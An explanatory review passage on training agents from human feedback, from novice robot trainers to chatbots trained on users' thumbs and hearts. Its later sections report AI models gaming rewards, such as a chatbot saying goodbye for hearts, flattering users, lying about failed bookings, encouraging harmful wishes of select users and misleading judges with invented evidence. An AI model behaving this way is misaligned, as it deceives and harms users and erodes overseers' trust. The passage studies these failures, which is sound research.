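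An earlier experiment in the same thesis supports this. A roboticist who had practised many times taught the robot a different task by the same method. The larger version of the task took an average of 55 minutes with rewards alone and 31 minutes with guidance. The novices' poor results in ten minutes are therefore weak evidence that they lacked the knowledge to give good feedback.

Confidence-Based Autonomy also required little skill. Participants picked from a list of three actions that the researchers had programmed, so they never had to control the robot's joints. A designer can therefore spare beginners from difficult controls without switching to approval, as long as the task breaks down into a few actions that people understand and someone programs those actions first.

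### Judging settings that a layperson can't name

Approval has a clearer advantage when the agent's choices mean nothing to the trainer. *APPLE* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) uses it to adjust the navigation program of a wheeled robot. The program has eight settings, including the maximum speed and how many possible movements it considers. A robot in a cluttered corridor needs different settings from one in an open hall, and choosing them normally takes an engineer. In APPLE, each action is a choice of settings, but the trainer only has to say whether the robot is driving well and doesn't need to know that the settings exist.

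APPLE learns much as TAMER does and also relies on the trainer to consider the consequences, so she still needs some foresight. An example from Wang and colleagues indicates why. A robot about to leave an open space through a narrow exit should slow down, so a trainer who approves of speed alone would teach it the wrong thing.

Two earlier systems also chose the robot's settings so that people didn't have to. In APPLD, a person drives the robot through the whole course and the program works out suitable settings from the drive. In APPLI, the person takes over only when the robot is doing badly. Wang and colleagues argue that beginners may be unable to drive the robot, or unwilling to for fear of crashing it. They tested APPLE against APPLI but not APPLD, reasoning that APPLI can outperform APPLD. The experiment therefore compares feedback with interventions but not with full demonstrations.

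On a physical robot, they measured the average time to get through two obstacle courses, with five runs for each entry.

| Settings | Training course | New course |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default | 143.1 seconds | 150.5 seconds |
| APPLI | 79.8 seconds | 86.4 seconds |
| APPLE | 75.2 seconds | 83.9 seconds |

Both methods clearly beat the default settings, but the differences between them are small enough to be due to chance. The trainer was one of the researchers, so the result isn't evidence about beginners. He followed the robot for about half an hour and pressed a button only when he thought it was driving badly. The program counted each half second without a press as approval.

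APPLE also needed some expertise before the feedback began. It chose among the default settings and four sets that APPLI had already learned from a person's interventions. Wang and colleagues found that without reasonably good sets to choose from, APPLE typically could not learn. They suggest that someone could instead roughly tune a few driving modes by hand, but that person would need to understand the settings. A layperson could then use approval to teach APPLE which mode suits each place.

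Wang and colleagues tested finer grades of feedback in simulation. Three levels worked significantly better than two, and more levels usually added little. A formula generated the feedback, 2.5 million signals in all, by rewarding speed towards the next part of the route. At the simulated rate of one signal per second, a person would need 29 days without a break to give that many. They say that studying trainers with different levels of expertise is important future work.

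### Fifty people who didn't know the games

*GUIDE* provides better evidence about trainers with no task expertise. Zhang, Ji and colleagues recruited 50 adults with no prior knowledge of the algorithm or the three games. Participants rated the agent by moving the mouse over a window, so they could grade every step without pressing anything. To allow for reaction time, the program applied each rating to what the agent did one second earlier, or two seconds earlier in bowling.

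After ten minutes, the learned model of the trainer's ratings replaced the trainer for another ten. In the two maze games, treasure and hide-and-seek, agents trained by these people did much better on average than agents using the same learning algorithm without a trainer. The human-trained agents also beat an improved version of Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points. In bowling, all the methods did about equally well.

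These results are surprising in one respect, because GUIDE adds the ratings to the game's own reward and uses a discount factor of 0.99, and maximising approval in this way led Knox and Stone's robots to walk in circles. The games' own rewards may have prevented this here. In the mazes, the agent earns 10 points for finding the treasure and loses 1 point for each step. The highest possible rating is +1, so the agent can't gain points by wandering, even with constant approval.

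People without experience of the task can therefore give useful feedback, at least when they can quickly see what a good outcome looks like. The study doesn't show that they would have been worse at demonstrating the task, since nobody demonstrated it, and steering through a maze to a treasure is presumably not very difficult.

The participants also took six short tests before training:

- lining up a ball with a target by eye
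- clicking as soon as the screen changed colour
- predicting where a moving ball would go
- recognising a shape after rotating it mentally
- finding the piece that fits another piece
- identifying a maze from a video of someone moving through it

People who did better on the tests overall tended to train better agents (p = 0.001). The strength of the relationship is unclear because Zhang and colleagues print a correlation coefficient greater than 1, which is impossible. Scores on the tests of rotating and fitting shapes were the best predictors. Zhang and colleagues also report a link between reaction speed and results in hide and seek, where the situation changes quickly and a late rating is more likely to be applied to the wrong action. Some of the individual links could be due to chance, since there were six tests and three games.

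Lists of what a trainer might need to know usually leave out abilities such as responding quickly and following movement through a maze. Two people who understand a task equally well may still differ in these abilities. Researchers comparing novices with experts would have to account for this, or they could mistake quick reactions for knowledge.

Newer studies haven't made such a comparison. The eight people who rated robot clips for Kharyal and colleagues had different levels of expertise, but eight is too few to divide into groups. Agents that learned from their ratings did slightly worse than agents that learned from simulated ratings, probably because people make mistakes that the simulation doesn't.

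### Showing the trainer what the agent needs

If trainers know too little about how the agent is learning, the agent could show them. Li, Whiteson and colleagues tried this with Tetris in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*. They recruited people online, some with a background in artificial intelligence and at least eight who couldn't program. Participants had a week to train a TAMER agent for as long as they liked, and 51 provided usable data.

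One group saw only the game. Another also saw a bar chart of how many lines the agent had cleared in each game. For a third group, the chart showed how uncertain the agent was about each placement. The program compared the board with the three most similar boards for which the trainer had already given feedback, and drew a taller bar the more the board differed from them. Li and colleagues hoped this would draw trainers' attention to the situations where the agent most needed help.

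| | Game only | Lines cleared | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trainers | 16 | 16 | 19 |
| Time spent training | | 2.2 times more | 1.3 times more |
| Amount of feedback | | 1.7 times more | 3.9 times more |
| Average lines per game after training | 926.5 | 1,241.8 | 645.1 |

Both charts made people train longer and give more feedback, but the people who gave the most feedback trained the worst agents on average. Neither group's agents differed significantly from those of the first group (p = 0.27 for lines cleared and 0.24 for uncertainty), so the chart of lines cleared may not have helped and the chart of uncertainty may not have hurt. Li and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that performance increased with the chart of lines cleared.

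Li and colleagues explain the pattern with the saying "you get what you measure". Any key press lowered the uncertainty bar, whether or not the feedback was right, so people may have pressed keys just to shrink it. To test this, they took the records of the first group and added random approval or disapproval to a quarter of the placements that had received no response. New agents that learned from these records did about as badly as those in the uncertainty group. Random presses could produce the drop in performance, if there was one, but the simulation can't show that people pressed at random.

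In the first Tetris experiment, agents cleared only about 66 lines. Here, agents cleared more than 900 even without a chart, but they had 46 features instead of about 20, and their trainers had a week instead of fifteen minutes. The low scores in the first experiment were probably due more to the agents and the short sessions than to what people could judge.

Another way to help trainers is to make behaviours easier to compare. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an interface that lets people compare groups of behaviours rather than pairs. Ten experts used it and an ordinary pairwise interface for 21 minutes each. Nine gave more preferences with the new interface, and it produced the better policy in seven of the ten sessions. If the two interfaces were equally good, the new one would still do better in seven or more sessions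 about 17% of the time. Eight of the ten experts already knew about this kind of training, so it is also unclear whether the interface would help a beginner.

### Training the trainers

Trainers can also practise before they teach. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) taught novices to give better numerical rewards to a robot arm. The novices looked at a picture of the arm's position and next movement, then set a slider to show how much reward it should get. The paper calls these rewards "demonstrations", although the novices never moved the arm.

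The first task was to reach a point. The ideal reward, with distances in millimetres, was:

−0.01 × (distance from the target)² − 0.01 × (length of the movement)²

If the arm is 40 mm from the target and moves 30 mm, the reward is −16 − 9 = −25. The reward is the same whether the arm moves towards the target or away from it. The robot's algorithm adds up later rewards, so it can learn that moving closer leads to smaller penalties. The second term, −9, discourages large, jerky movements.

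Most people would probably give a higher reward for moving towards the target, and Sun and colleagues call it counterintuitive that the reward doesn't depend on direction. So the novices partly had to learn how the agent learns. Ho and colleagues found that people naturally use rewards to show whether an action was right, and these novices had to stop doing that. A TAMER agent would have needed the natural response, because its discount factor is 0 and a reward that doesn't depend on direction can't teach it which way to go.

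Sun and colleagues divided 20 novices into two groups of 10. Everyone rated eight movements for each of two tasks, practised on the first task, and then rated movements for both tasks again. During practice, one group saw the ideal reward next to their own. The exercises changed one thing at a time: first the movement's direction, then the distance from the target, then the movement's length.

With this guidance, the error in people's rewards for the practised task fell by 83%, and the robot's path came 89% closer to the ideal one (p = 0.013). The other group didn't improve significantly. So a short course can teach beginners to give rewards that suit the agent, at least on a task where the experimenters already know the right answer.

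The second task, reaching a line instead of a point, tested whether the skill carried over. The guided group's error fell by 64%. The robot's path came 70% closer to the ideal, but this change was not significant (p = 0.27). Sun and colleagues still present it in the abstract as an effect of the training. They suggest that several policies earn the same total reward on this task, so better rewards need not produce a noticeably better path. The p-values for the errors, such as 0.000000005 for the second task, are far smaller than a test on ten people could produce. Sun and colleagues must have counted each of the 80 ratings separately, which overstates how certain the result is for people in general.

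Sun and colleagues also trained ten more novices to demonstrate, by specifying the right movement for each position. When the robot had to reach the point, demonstrations led to a more accurate path than rewards for movements of up to about 2.8 seconds, and rewards did better for longer ones. For the line, the switch came at about 0.7 seconds. The researchers don't report a significance test for this comparison, but it is fairer than the 2011 pilot in that both groups of teachers had been trained in the method they used.

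## Thumbs up and thumbs down in training language models

The trainers in all these experiments knew they were training something. A chatbot user who presses the thumbs-up under an answer may only want to say thanks, but the company that runs the chatbot can record the press and train on it. The user is then the trainer, the conversation so far is the state, and the chatbot's whole answer is a single action.

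The agent is a *large language model*, a neural network that writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It first learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, and then usually learns from examples of good answers. Training on feedback comes after that.

### From a heart to a reward

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how they did this with Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. They used a heart emoji, which users can attach to an answer by holding a finger on it. Their method has four steps:

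1. Log the conversations. Each record contains up to ten earlier turns, the user's latest message and the chatbot's answer, with a 1 if the user gave the answer a heart and a 0 if not.
2. Select the records. Only about one answer in a thousand gets a heart, so the team included enough of these to make up a tenth of a million examples. At that rate, it takes about 100 million answers to collect 100,000 hearts.
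3. Train a second language model to predict the probability *p* that an answer will get a heart. Its loss is −log *p* if the user gave one and −log(1 − *p*) if she didn't. If it predicts 0.2, for example, the loss is 1.61 with a heart and 0.22 without.
4. Train the chatbot on the predictions. It writes four answers to each message, the second model scores them, and training makes the highest-scoring answer more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from its original behaviour.

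The third step is much like TAMER, except that a chatbot can't score every possible answer, so it samples a few. Each answer is scored on its own, without adding up approval from later turns, so the chatbot can't exploit positive circuits.

A bigger problem is that most of the zeros come from people who pressed nothing, many of whom may have liked the answer. Users also rarely give a heart to a refusal, even when the chatbot was right to refuse. Han and colleagues tried filtering out the records that would discourage proper refusals, but this helped only slightly, so they kept the records and relied on a separate safety reward.

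They chose hearts over thumbs because hearts were more closely associated with people coming back. When the share of first-day answers with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, and people who like the chatbot would probably both give more hearts and come back.

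### One answer or two

The usual method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), relies on paid raters' pairwise preferences between answers to the same message. A reward model gives the two answers scores r₁ and r₂, and estimates the probability that the rater prefers the first as:

σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73%, and so do scores of 7 and 6. Anything that raises both scores equally, such as a pleasant topic or a generous rater, therefore leaves the probability unchanged.

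A user's rating of a single answer can also reflect the conversation around it, and without the same user's rating of a different answer to the same message, that effect doesn't cancel out. Meta's users, for example, often gave a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, when the chatbot was saying goodbye. The program may attribute the heart to the goodbye rather than to the friendly conversation that was ending, even though its input includes that conversation.

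Single verdicts also have advantages. They cost the company nothing, come from the people who use the chatbot, and can show that an answer was bad even if every alternative would have been worse. Han and colleagues argue that paid raters follow guidelines that may not reflect what users want. But users choose when to respond, whereas paid raters judge whatever they are given, so users' verdicts come disproportionately from certain people and certain kinds of conversation.

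### Learning from single verdicts

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains the chatbot directly on approved and disapproved answers, without a separate reward model. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Their *prospect theory* holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point.

KTO first measures how much training has changed the probability of an answer y to a message x:

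r = log[π(y|x) ÷ π_ref(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the chatbot now gives this answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability before this stage of training. The reference point, z₀, is the average of r over the answers the chatbot now gives. The loss is:

approved answer: λ_D × [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))]

disapproved answer: λ_U × [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))]

The weights λ_D and λ_U are normally 1. The setting β controls how quickly the loss levels off, and 0.1 usually works well.

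Suppose training has made each of an answer's 600 tokens 2% more likely. The whole answer is then 1.02⁶⁰⁰ times as likely as before, so r is about 12. If z₀ is 2, β(r − z₀) is 1. The loss is 0.27 if the user approved of the answer and 0.73 if she disapproved. In the second case, training can reduce the loss to 0.27 by making the answer less likely until r is −8.

If r and z₀ both rise by 10, the loss stays the same, so the chatbot can't reduce it by drifting away from its original behaviour in general. It has to favour approved answers over the others it gives. This is a little like COACH, which also compares an action with what the agent usually does, but in COACH the trainer makes the comparison, while here it is built into the formula.

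The formula also limits the damage from mistaken presses. If someone accidentally approves of an answer that training has made very unlikely, with r − z₀ at −60, the slope of the loss is only about 1% of its maximum, so the press has almost no effect. The drawback is that KTO may also give almost no weight to correct verdicts that are hard for the chatbot to learn from.

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO, a popular method that learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. On a test of school mathematics, one model scored 40.0% after DPO and 53.5% after KTO on the same data. It still scored 50.0% when KTO used only one answer from each pair. In another test, they threw away 90% of the good answers, raised λ_D to about 13 to compensate, and still got better results than with DPO. (If users press thumbs-up much more than thumbs-down, as the positive bias of other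 trainers suggests, λ_U would need to be higher instead.)

However, these verdicts came from existing preference pairs, not from users' thumbs. Ethayarajh and colleagues labelled the winner of each pair "good" and the loser "bad", which they call a naive assumption. Even when they used only one answer per pair, its label came from a comparison with another answer to the same message. The results show that KTO can learn from unpaired labels, but not how well it works when users respond only when they feel like it. *MR-Align* (2025) later built on KTO to make reasoning models more factual.

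### More hearts and more goodbyes

Han and colleagues tested their method on real users. They trained three versions of a chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts. Each version then answered at least a million messages.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in rate of hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
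| Change in helpfulness score | | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The model that predicted hearts had looked very reliable, since its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. But none of those versions had trained on its predictions. Once the chatbot did, it learned to use whatever phrases the model associated with hearts. One was "bye", because answers containing it had received hearts twice as often as the average answer. The chatbot sometimes said goodbye when the user had only just said hello, and in one conversation the user typed gibberish and the chatbot repeatedly said goodbye.

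*Reward hacking* is when a chatbot learns to exploit flaws in its reward. Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only at the higher weight, because the version with the lower weight didn't repeat its goodbyes. But that version said "bye" almost three times as often as the original, and both versions trained on hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the original did. Han and colleagues also write that the chatbots gained up to 28% more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in the helpfulness score.

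At a rate of one heart per thousand answers, the gains are about 97 and 280 extra hearts per million answers. The larger gain is clearly more than chance. The smaller gain has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 19%, calculated as if every message were independent. Since one person can send many messages, the true interval is probably wider and could include zero.

The chatbots became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship advice and casual conversation. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the answer also scores well for helpfulness. This might prevent pointless goodbyes, but only if the helpfulness model gives them low scores.

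### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update reached all users on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

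OpenAI combines several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Giving more weight to the signal from thumbs can make training favour flattery, even if both signals score every answer as before. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the signal from thumbs scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, by 0.76 to 0.54. If each signal has half the weight, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.60.

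OpenAI published no results from training without the thumbs ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem the ratings caused. Paid raters' preferences can also encourage flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which preference data skews the reward, which then changes the model's behaviour.

OpenAI did not test specifically for sycophancy before the launch. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but it scored well on other tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted the users and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong. In such trials, OpenAI measures, among other things, how often people press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up by flattering people will do well on that measure, so the trial was poorly suited to catching the problem.

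Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, add a testing phase for volunteers, and treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch even when user trials looked good. Its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may be difficult, since Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as whether users come back can be much harder to predict from individual answers. OpenAI did not say it would stop using thumbs, which it still considered useful, particularly because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong.

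### Finding the users who can be manipulated

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that a chatbot can also learn to behave badly with only certain users, which is harder to notice than flattering everyone. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and give the feedback. They repeatedly collected conversations, gave the best a thumbs-up and the worst a thumbs-down, and trained the chatbot on them with KTO.

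| Conversation | What the simulated users liked | What the chatbot learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the user |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of going |
| Advice on trying something harmful | The pleasant experience that followed | To leave out the dangers |
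| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The chatbot learned these behaviours within a few rounds, even though most of the behaviours went against its safety training. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy conversations more realistic by having only some users reward harmful advice. Even when just 2% of users did so, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and give everyone else appropriate advice.

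Targeting gullible users can increase a chatbot's average reward even when there are few of them. Suppose good advice earns +1 from most people and −1 from the 2% who want encouragement, and harmful advice earns the reverse. Giving everyone good advice earns an average of 0.96, and giving everyone harmful advice earns −0.96. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart earns 1. In the main experiment, the users' descriptions implied who was gullible, but the chatbot still learned to target gullible users when the descriptions didn't imply this.

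Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix in data from ordinary safety training. This did little to stop the harmful therapy advice, even when the safety data made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. A company that relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

For the second remedy, another language model removed harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but began to discourage people from booking at all. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

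Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic, particularly in the conversations about trying something harmful. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how often real users would reward manipulation. They provide better evidence that a chatbot can learn in training to identify such users, if they exist and the conversation reveals who they are. Using paid raters is safer in this respect, because the chatbot usually has no information about them and can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share.

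### When the person can't check the answer

Judging is easier than doing only if the judge can see what an action led to. In the booking task, the simulated users couldn't see that the booking had failed, so they approved of the lie.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested people on two tasks where answers are hard to check. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but at about 5,000 tokens it was too long for most people to read in that time. In the second task, a model wrote a computer program, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to write and run tests and decide whether it worked.

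Wen and colleagues compared the models' answers before and after reinforcement learning. For the questions, they trained one model on a reward learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and another on a reward learned from general chatbot preferences. For the programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They instead rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

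| | Questions, specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in people's approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong judgements, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' work more often, although it was hardly more likely to be correct. When the model was trained with the specific reward, they were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random. Carelessness doesn't explain this, because they used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

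The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and sometimes passed every test a student wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained models on whether the work was correct, their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

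Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the code had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer from them. The reward model wasn't given the passages, so it couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and the question-answering model could increase its reward only by sounding convincing. Carroll also worked on the manipulation study, and all three accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead.

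Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, this time giving both models the full passage. They also used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to learn, but not all of the original result, although they attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing information. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, for which the code had cut short about a third of the problems.

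Wen and colleagues replied in a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said cutting long texts is common, and that they had hidden the passage from the reward model on purpose, to represent people who have no time to check a long source. But the paper didn't mention this and presented the method as standard practice.

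The human results are still evidence that people can be misled in this way, but the critique casts doubt on how often ordinary training would produce a model that misleads them. In the experiment, the judge couldn't check the answer and the model usually couldn't know it. When the model was given the full passage, answering correctly turned out to be an effective way to earn the reward.

Some proposed remedies give the judge more information. *RLHS* (2025) proposes hindsight simulation, which shows the judge the simulated consequences of an answer before the verdict. In the booking task, an accurate simulation could reveal that the traveller had no ticket. Another remedy is debate, in which models argue for opposing answers, so each has an incentive to point out the other's mistakes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) applies debate to training with feedback from AI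 systems, which may not have the same weaknesses as a person with three minutes to judge a long passage.
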